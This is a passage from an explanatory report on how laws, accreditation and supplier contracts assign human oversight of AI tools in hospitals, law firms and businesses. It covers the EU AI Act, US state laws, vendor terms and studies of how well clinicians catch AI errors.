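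Medical AI mostly becomes high-risk under the AI Act when it is a product, or a safety component of one, that medical device law requires an outside body to assess. The Act's duties for high-risk systems add to the existing rules for devices, as Eglovitch (2026) explains in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose will usually fall outside these rules, much as it does in the United States.

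Annex III lists particular uses in each of eight other areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call this list exhaustive. Whether a system is covered depends on the purpose its provider states, as in American device law.

But the EU treats the human reviewer differently. Under the FDA's fourth criterion, software can avoid review partly because a professional can check the basis of its advice. Under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot take a system off the Annex III list merely by adding a person to check it. The provider of a high-risk system must arrange human oversight anyway. A provider can still claim an exemption for a narrow task, such as sorting documents, if the system does not profile people. But it cannot avoid the list by splitting a system into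 harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess the parts together. The EU's approach is sounder because it does not assume, without evidence, that a reviewer will catch the errors.

Most use of AI by lawyers falls outside the list. The relevant entry covers systems for use by a judicial authority or on its behalf (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). The law firm Cuatrecasas (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude tools for lawyers because lawyers do not act on a court's behalf, but notes that the guidelines are not binding. The entry also covers alternative dispute resolution, so a lawyer who sits as an arbitrator may fall within it.

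A program might read the facts of a case, pick the relevant precedents and suggest how they apply. The European Commission considers such a program high-risk if it is meant for judges, but not if it is meant for the lawyers who argue before them. The distinction has some logic, because the judge decides the case, while a lawyer has an opponent with a reason to check. But in the Georgia murder case, fake citations in the prosecutor's brief ended up in the judge's order. Under the European scheme, errors could reach a judgment the same way, from a lawyer's tool that the high-risk rules don't cover.

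The Commission treats court transcription similarly. It accepts that errors in an AI transcript could affect people's fundamental rights, but says that a tool that only transcribes is not high-risk. The tool might become high-risk if it also summarised the key arguments for the judge. This distinction looks weak given that Whisper has invented sentences in its transcripts. An invented sentence in a witness's testimony could matter more than a clumsy summary.

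However, if a law firm uses AI to filter applications for a trainee post, the high-risk rules in Article 26 will normally apply. The firm may therefore have stricter AI-specific duties towards the applicants than towards its clients.

### When a hospital becomes a provider

A hospital that changes a product can take on the developer's duties as well as its own. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, this happens if the hospital puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third case could easily apply to a hospital that sets up a general chatbot to recommend doses. The hospital would then have to meet the provider's requirements, including the design duties in Article 14.

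The original provider must supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. A hospital would most want the information about limitations and failures, and a deployer that becomes a provider has a stronger claim to it than one that simply buys the product. But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of use may be enough. The hospital would then have to assess the system without any right to the original provider's help.

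The rule may also favour hospitals that leave chatbot use informal. A hospital that adapts a chatbot for dosing, with its own tests and safeguards, could become a provider. If another hospital tolerates doctors using the same chatbot in a browser, it is much less clear that anyone has changed the system's purpose. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on duties along the supply chain and on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Until the Commission settles the point, a cautious hospital lawyer might well advise against adapting the chatbot, even though that is the more responsible course.

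### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties before most of them had taken effect. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. For the uses listed in Annex III, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The duties were postponed mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Cooley explains that companies would have had to prove compliance before they knew the benchmarks.

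Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, the high-risk rules will not apply to that model until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units and "operators", which include deployers. If a manufacturer sold the first unit of a scan reader in July 2028, a hospital could buy another in 2029 and have no Article 26 duties for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this deadline may apply to some public hospitals.

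This exemption suits machines that stay the same for years. AI products change often, as CERRE points out, so its scope will depend heavily on which changes count as "significant".

The amendment also weakened the duty in Article 4 on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 to every organisation that provides or deploys AI, whatever the level of risk. Organisations originally had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of literacy. They must now "take measures to support" its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. (Cooley's summary could leave the impression that the duty has passed to the Commission and the member states. Governments must now help, but the duty itself still binds providers and deployers.)

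Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, takes this to mean that organisations should document their training but need not certify anyone's competence. Legislators understandably wanted to spare small businesses a burden. But Article 4 is one of the few parts of the Act that apply to a law firm using a chatbot for research, and the firm can now comply without knowing whether its lawyers learned anything. Article 26 still imposes the stricter duty to assign competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems.

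Another change could put the hospital's duties and the manufacturer's under different laws. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit parts of the AI Act for regulated products because other EU law already gives equal protection. It may limit the manufacturer's duties, as provider, to design for oversight and to write instructions for use. It cannot limit Article 26, so hospitals will still have to follow the instructions and carry out the oversight measures, but the content of both might come from device law.

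### American rules for hospitals

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 26 for private hospitals. The nearest federal duty comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under that section covers "patient care decision support tools", from AI systems to paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, hospitals and doctors have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

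The American Medical Association supports a ban on discrimination by clinical algorithms but strongly opposed new liability for the physicians who use them, according to its *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (November 2024). Doctors who can't inspect a tool's training data have a fair complaint. But a hospital can compare the tool's errors across its own patients without seeing that data, so the duty makes more sense for the hospital than for the individual doctor.

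The rule still stood in October 2026, when ONC relied on it to help justify ending the model cards, but with fewer disclosures from developers, it may require less of hospitals. The government said that, in deciding what counts as a reasonable effort, it would consider an organisation's size and resources, and whether the developer had told the organisation about possible discrimination. The rule also does not cover inaccuracy that affects all groups equally, such as a sepsis alert that misses two-thirds of cases in every group of patients.

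Accreditation could reach further, because many hospitals rely on it to qualify for Medicare payments. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with CHAI, the coalition behind the voluntary model card. The two organisations ask hospitals to set up a governance structure, check tools for risk and bias, train staff and monitor quality after deployment. They also encourage hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially, so that hospitals can learn from each other's mistakes.

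This guidance comes closer to the work Michigan did than anything in Section 1557, but it is voluntary, and so was the certification the Joint Commission planned to build on it. Hospitals that already have an AI committee are the most likely to apply for certification. Accreditors could change that by requiring local testing for accreditation itself, though a small hospital would then need someone to do the testing.

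### How many hospitals test their tools

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report some local testing. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias.

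The figures for 2024 were higher. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (ONC, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their health records. Roughly four in five of these hospitals said they had evaluated its accuracy, and about three-quarters had evaluated it for bias. The two analyses may not count evaluation in the same way, so the difference probably overstates the improvement.

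A hospital can also truthfully answer yes after a very modest check. The surveys record whether a hospital evaluated its models, but little about how many patients the evaluation covered or whether the hospital changed anything as a result. A hospital that asked a few doctors whether the alerts seemed sensible might give the same answer as one that repeated Michigan's analysis.

Nong and colleagues found that local evaluation was more common at hospitals with high operating margins, at those in a larger health system, and at those that built their own models. Most hospitals bought their models from the company that supplied their health records software, so those least able to test a tool were often relying on the vendor's claims about it. These surveys covered predictive models, so they don't show how many hospitals have tested the general chatbots their doctors open in a browser. A hospital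 can hardly test a chatbot if it doesn't know that anyone is using it.

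## How contracts assign oversight in business use of language models

A retailer that puts a chatbot on its website usually has no accreditor and no licensed staff. Several recent laws covering the language models behind such chatbots mainly bind the companies that train the models, so the retailer's own duties depend mostly on its contracts.

### Laws on the most capable models

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a developer that releases one must publish a report stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

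The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The definition excludes a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy to thousands of customers, or one that gives doctors a wrong dose for one patient at a time.

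SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the developer is the one that deploys it. The retailer, which European law would call the deployer, has no duties under the Act's safety rules.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's definitions. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a death after they lose control of a model, within 72 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act gives injured people no new right to sue, and a large developer can still argue that somebody else, quite possibly the business that used the model, was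 responsible for the harm.

On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU AI Act covers more of the market, because its basic duties apply to general-purpose models well below the frontier. A developer must document the model for product makers, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A business that only uses the model has none of these duties, but it does have the weakened duty to support AI literacy and some transparency duties. If its use is high-risk, it will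 also have the Article 26 duties once they apply.

CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, objected to the California and New York bills because they ignored downstream deployers, who can make a model less safe by modifying it. The group's members would benefit from sharing the burden, but the objection is fair because a developer cannot test the instructions that a customer will write next year. The law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, expects the Act to affect most New York businesses only indirectly, through the questions that companies ask their suppliers. A retailer can read the published restrictions before it buys, but it will not find out how often the model gets a returns policy wrong.

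### Colorado and California rules for businesses

Colorado does regulate businesses that use AI for important decisions. Its legislature passed a broad law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), applies from 1 January 2027 and covers AI that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care or public services.

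The Act defines "meaningful human review" unusually well. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, training for the task, and enough information to understand the output's limitations and main factors. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". But a business must offer this review only after a decision has gone against someone, only if that person asks, and only as far as is commercially reasonable. If a lender's software leads it to reject 1,000 applicants and 50 of them appeal, the lender can comply without anyone reviewing the other 950.

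Developers must give these businesses instructions for monitoring and human review, describe known limitations, and tell them about material updates within a reasonable time. The duty to disclose updates might cover the hospital chatbot's unannounced switch to a generic model if the switch affected who received care. Both sides must keep records for three years.

However, the Act leaves out most everyday business use. It exempts tools used only to summarise or draft material for human review of administrative work, and it exempts decisions such as customer service triage. It also exempts a chatbot that gives consumers information if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using it for them. A developer's contract terms therefore help determine whether the law applies to its product. That is reasonable if the developer enforces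 the policy, but the exemption requires only that the policy exist. A business that configures the chatbot to screen tenants anyway would lose the exemption and become the deployer. The developer's disclosure duties would apply only if somebody had marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the tool for that purpose.

California's new privacy regulations, which start on the same day, treat the human reviewer differently. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover software only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement. A business avoids them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Having a reviewer also takes a tool outside the rules under the FDA's exemption for decision support. Colorado's law still applies when a person makes the final decision,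 if the AI materially influenced it. It also covers small businesses and nonprofits that California's rules leave out.

Enforcement in Colorado may be light at first. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the state's attorney general said in October that the office would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Crenshaw wants at least a year's delay because such a statement does not bind the office. Consumer groups including EPIC want stronger rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the 2024 law had suspended enforcement. The state still held its hearing on the new rules, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January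 as the starting date.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the attorney general must give a business 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible, before suing. This requirement applies until 2030. The Act creates no new right for individuals to sue, but it sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases under existing law.

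### What suppliers require of their customers

Where no statute applies, the supplier writes the rules. Its usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with a model, and its terms of service cover ownership, warranties and who pays if something goes wrong.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 comes closest to a professional rule. If a business uses Claude to give consumers advice in areas such as law, health care, insurance or finance, a qualified professional must review the output before consumers receive it, and the business must disclose that it used AI. Anthropic says these requirements do not apply to dealings between businesses. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and forbids automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Amazon Web Services, a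 cloud provider that hosts models from many developers, tells customers to test their systems and arrange human oversight if they use AI for consequential decisions.

These policies are useful because they reach companies that no licensing board supervises. But like the Texas and California laws on doctors, they don't specify how thorough the review must be. A supplier that discovers a violation can suspend the customer. A consumer who received unreviewed advice usually cannot enforce a contract between two companies.

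The terms of service also tell customers to check the output. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, as of February 2026. Two researchers coded each document's clauses on ownership, responsibility, data and delegated use. They found the same basic arrangement throughout, in which the provider gives the user whatever rights it has in the output and the user takes responsibility for whether the output is correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms, for example, say that users own the output and must evaluate its accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate".

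The providers differ more on who covers losses. Either party may have to indemnify the other, and several providers require users to indemnify them. JetBrains requires users to defend it against claims arising from their inputs and outputs. Replit requires users to cover its losses from their use of the platform. A small company that ships faulty AI-written code could therefore have to compensate the AI provider as well as its own customers.

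OpenAI indemnifies its business customers against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, but not against losses from acting on a wrong answer. The indemnity excludes beta services and does not apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. That second condition is one of the few contract terms that give the customer a financial reason to keep a safeguard switched on.

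Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid. The standard business terms of Anthropic and OpenAI have generally set the cap at a year's fees. Some limit is understandable, since a developer that charges a few dollars for an answer cannot insure every decision a customer might base on it. But under the cap, the company best able to fix a recurring error pays very little of the losses that error causes.

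Treude's study is only a partial guide to business contracts because it covers coding tools and, for Anthropic, examines the consumer terms and usage policy. Large customers also negotiate their own agreements. A bank that spends millions on AI, for example, may get audit rights and a higher liability cap.

### A duty to check that leaves no record

A programmer who must review AI-written code should in principle be easy to supervise, because software teams record nearly everything. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) followed up Treude's work by comparing suppliers' terms with what their products record, using the documentation for four coding agents and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

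In software teams, a programmer proposes a change and a colleague normally approves it before it joins the main code. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion the tool produces. Cursor also offers a product that can approve low-risk changes itself, up to a maximum risk level set by the customer. The user is still responsible for the code, even if nobody has read it. GitHub's log can show that a review was submitted and whether the reviewer was an AI agent, but it has no field for what the reviewer assessed.

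GitHub enforces part of the check through its software. Its own cloud agent cannot approve or merge the changes it proposes, and the person who gave it the task cannot approve them either, so if the team requires approvals, a second person must give one. This is stronger than a sentence in the terms of service because nobody can forget to follow it. But as Farrag and Saber point out, it only compels a click, which a reviewer can give without reading anything.

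The written duty to check output also varies with the type of customer. GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate output. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in three documents for customers with volume licences, although general law or a document they did not retrieve might impose one. Sourcegraph tells business customers that they are "solely responsible" for reviewing outputs. Anthropic puts a duty to check in both its consumer and commercial terms.

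Even careful readers can get these documents wrong. Farrag and Saber recorded eight cases in which a supplier's documentation did not address some point, and later readers refuted five of these findings. A business owner who skims the terms before accepting them is unlikely to work out which checks the supplier performs and which it leaves to the customer.

### One wrong answer and four companies

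Suppose a furniture retailer rents a customer service chatbot from a software vendor. The vendor built the chatbot on a language model that it accesses through a cloud provider, and a fourth company developed the model. The retailer accepts returns for 30 days, but the chatbot starts telling some customers that they have 90.

The table shows a typical arrangement, though a contract can change almost any entry.

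| Company | What it can test | Which logs it sees | How it learns of a model update | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model on general tasks | Usually none of these conversations, if the cloud provider hosts the model | It makes the update | The model, for all its customers |
| Cloud provider | The hosting service | Technical records, and conversations only as its contracts allow | From the developer | The vendor's access |
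| Software vendor | The finished chatbot | The conversations, if it keeps them | From the cloud provider | The chatbot, or the new version if the old one is still available |
| Retailer | The chatbot's answers to its own customers' questions | Whatever the vendor shows it | From the vendor, if the vendor passes on the news | The chatbot on its own website |

Suppose the developer retires the old model and the cloud provider warns the vendor. The vendor tests the new model on a standard set of questions, none of which concerns the retailer's returns policy, and it does better than the old one. The vendor then switches models without telling the retailer, because its contract doesn't require notice. Nobody has broken a contract, and each supplier has done some testing.

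The retailer is now the only company likely to recognise the error, and it has no reason to look. Suppose the chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a week and gets the returns period wrong in 1% of them. An employee who reads 50 random conversations each week has only a 39% chance of seeing a wrong answer in the first week. After four weeks the chance is 87%, but by then about 80 customers have received a wrong answer. If the retailer honours those answers at $200 each, it loses $16,000. If the vendor's liability is capped at a year's fees of $10,000, the retailer must bear at least $6,000 of that loss, and it may recover nothing if the vendor has disclaimed the accuracy of the answers.

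A notice clause would have cost less. With two weeks' warning, the retailer could have asked the new version 100 questions about its own policies and compared the answers with the old version's. It would also have needed access to the full conversations and a named person at the vendor who could restore the old model. But the vendor can promise two weeks' notice only if the cloud provider gives it more. Each company contracts with its neighbour in the supply chain, so if a company nearer the developer doesn't make a promise, it is hard for the vendor to make that promise to the retailer.

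The retailer can take the chatbot off its website in a few minutes and send customers to a phone line, but switching off a tool that hospital staff depend on for notes or prescriptions may itself cause harm. A right to stop the tool is therefore worth less to a hospital that has no plan for working without it.

Colorado's update notices would not help this retailer, because a returns period is not a consequential decision. The frontier laws would not help either, since the error is nowhere near catastrophic.

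### People outside the contract

The retailer's customers did not sign the vendor's terms, and courts need not treat those terms as decisive. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said that travellers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

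In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, but the reasoning is ordinary enough that businesses should expect other courts to use it. Air Canada could try to recover the money from a supplier, but no supplier contract could have defeated Moffatt's claim.

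*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether someone outside the contract can also hold the vendor liable. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday answered that the employers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed several discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

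Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated. The agency theory matters because it depends on the work the software did. If an employer delegates rejecting applicants to a vendor, a clause making the employer responsible for compliance may determine which company reimburses the other, but it does not necessarily remove the vendor from the applicant's lawsuit. The employer can also be sued for the same decision, so it cannot assume that only the vendor will be liable.

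Australia's federal employment department agreed to pay Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the report's publication in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund the final instalment.

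The department had a contract and could get some money back. Welfare recipients, whose payments the report concerned, had no contract with Deloitte and received none of the refund. The department and the firm both had reason to check the references before publication, but an outside reader found the errors. Deloitte and the department said the corrections did not change the report's recommendations. That may be so, but it is a poor defence of the review process, because if the errors were harmless, that was by chance.

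### Hospitals and AI developers disagree about agents

Contracts become harder to write when the AI acts without waiting for approval. In October, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quoted Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, describing a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them. Hospitals fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records. Anderson said that in most states the provider is liable if a patient is harmed, whether or not the provider uses AI.

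This is one man's account, and it doesn't identify the hospitals, the developers or the clauses in dispute. The disagreement is plausible, though, because the standard terms fit agents badly. Treude observes that these terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own use of the product. That makes sense when a person asks for a paragraph and reads it, but less sense when a hospital asks an agent to clear a backlog of referrals and the agent chooses which records to open, which other tools to use and whom to contact.

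Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, use the term "solution autonomy" for this arrangement, in which the user sets the goal and the AI chooses the means. They would keep the user primarily responsible but also assign duties to developers and other suppliers according to what each contributes, knows and can prevent. The hospital could decide which records the referral agent may open and keep the power to suspend it. The developer could be responsible for making the agent obey those limits and for warning the hospital when an update changes the agent's behaviour. A contract could already set these terms without a new law. But the developer would have to make promises about behaviour it cannot fully predict, and the hospital would have to accept the remaining risk without seeing how the agent works.

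Some companies may accept a share of that risk. Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in Utah's pilot, has bought malpractice insurance, and Anderson takes this as a sign that more technology companies will accept shared liability. This is modest evidence, because an insurer can price one narrow task in one state much more easily than a general agent with access to a hospital's records.

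## How well professionals catch AI errors

Medical boards, courts, the EU AI Act and most suppliers' terms rely on a person to correct the AI's mistakes, but none of them specifies how many mistakes that person must catch. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of errors they notice and correct. Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 clinical notes and makes a serious error in 50 of them. A doctor with a catch rate of 60% corrects 30 and signs the other 20 uncorrected. The doctor may also introduce errors by changing notes that were right. If this happens in just over 3% of the 950 good notes, it adds about 30 errors, leaving about as many as there were before the review.

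Studies are most useful when they report the effects of correct and wrong AI advice separately. Average accuracy can rise even if doctors miss most of the AI's errors, because the AI is usually right.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch an AI's errors, a reviewer needs information that did not come from the AI. A radiologist has the scan, but a doctor who checks an AI scribe's note after the vendor has erased the audio has only their memory of the visit. The reviewer also needs the skill to judge the output, enough time to do it, and the authority to overrule the system without a penalty for falling behind. It also helps reviewers to find out when they were wrong. A radiologist who dismisses a warning may learn from a later biopsy that the warning was right, whereas a doctor who signs a note with an invented symptom may never learn of the error.

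*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often than others do, and that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check independently.

In most experiments, participants are free to ignore the AI and are not rushed by a queue of patients. The results may therefore overstate how well reviewers on a busy ward catch AI errors, although participants may also try less hard when no patient is at risk.

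### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

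The setting was artificial, because the AI was wrong much more often than real products are and no patient depended on the answer. But frequent errors ought to make people suspicious, so radiologists would not necessarily do better with a product that is wrong once in a hundred scans.

An AI can also mislead professionals by failing to flag something. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI, according to Sánchez. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But it tested the same readers under both conditions, so it directly measures how the AI affected their detection rate.

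A randomised trial from the summer of 2025 found that language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

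The doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the flawed-advice group. These averages understate the effect of the flawed advice because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the flawed-advice group's first choice was correct in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The trial can't show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice, because no group worked without AI.

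*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings of heart traces in routine care. Clinicians accepted the computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases, and about one case in ten led to unnecessary drugs.

In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. Warning doctors that the advice comes from a machine may therefore not be enough to prevent this.

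### Telling good advice from bad

A doctor who ignored all AI advice would avoid these errors but lose the benefit of correct advice, which can be large. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

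The physicians were fairly good at judging when to accept CORA's answer. They switched to it 64% of the time when only CORA was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when only they were right. But both figures depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one citation seemed to support CORA |
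|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopts the right answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician keeps the right answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

Checking the sources was sensible, since CORA was right far more often when its citations supported its answer. The check failed when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. These failures cast some doubt on the assumption behind the FDA's exemption for decision support, that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation can review it independently.

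The bottom row of the table covers only 48 decisions. The physicians also sorted the cases into columns by their own judgement, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it.

Pathologists did much better in a randomised trial of an AI for lung tissue samples. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 of those errors, or one in ten, met the trial's strict definition of harm, in which a pathologist adopted the wrong output. Pathologists would presumably have got some of the others wrong without any AI. They had the tissue image in front of them, which is the best kind of independent information.

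Doctors may also trust an AI too little. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases, with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports that their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors using AI outperformed those using conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. However, they did not automatically do better than the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies with the same overall result, and notes that highly trained experts are especially prone to override algorithms, even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate.

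These results complicate the case for human review. If a model is right more often than the doctor who checks it, the doctor adds safety only by overruling it when it is wrong. But written cases favour the model, because someone has already gathered the relevant facts and written them down. On a ward, the doctor may notice something that nobody recorded.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for specialist appointments, and it also found no sign that doctors simply copied the AI. Software trained to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not did hardly better than chance. This is reassuring about copying, but the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot.

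### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for AI-supported work comes from a breast screening trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method. Both methods gave the all-clear to 98.5% of women without cancer.

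Interval cancers, those found between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Much of the benefit probably came from the workflow. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A radiologist therefore still looked at every scan, and the second reader focused on the women most likely to have cancer. The trial tested this whole arrangement, so it can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the scores.

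The results also show that radiologists and AI together found more cancers, but they don't show how often a radiologist found a cancer that the AI had scored low. The study of different software versions gives some idea of how many cancers the AI scores below the top. On Norwegian scans, the version used in the Swedish trial gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, only one radiologist would have read the scans of the women whose cancers scored lower, so a clinic that updates its software also changes which women get a second reader.

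Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the radiologists' judgments more independent of the AI. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional reading. The AI could not lead a radiologist to drop a finding, but this design did not save the radiologists' time.

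### AI as the checker at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, reversed the usual roles by having AI check its clinicians, who still make every decision. Most are clinical officers, with three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As they fill in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to read and acknowledge a warning before continuing.

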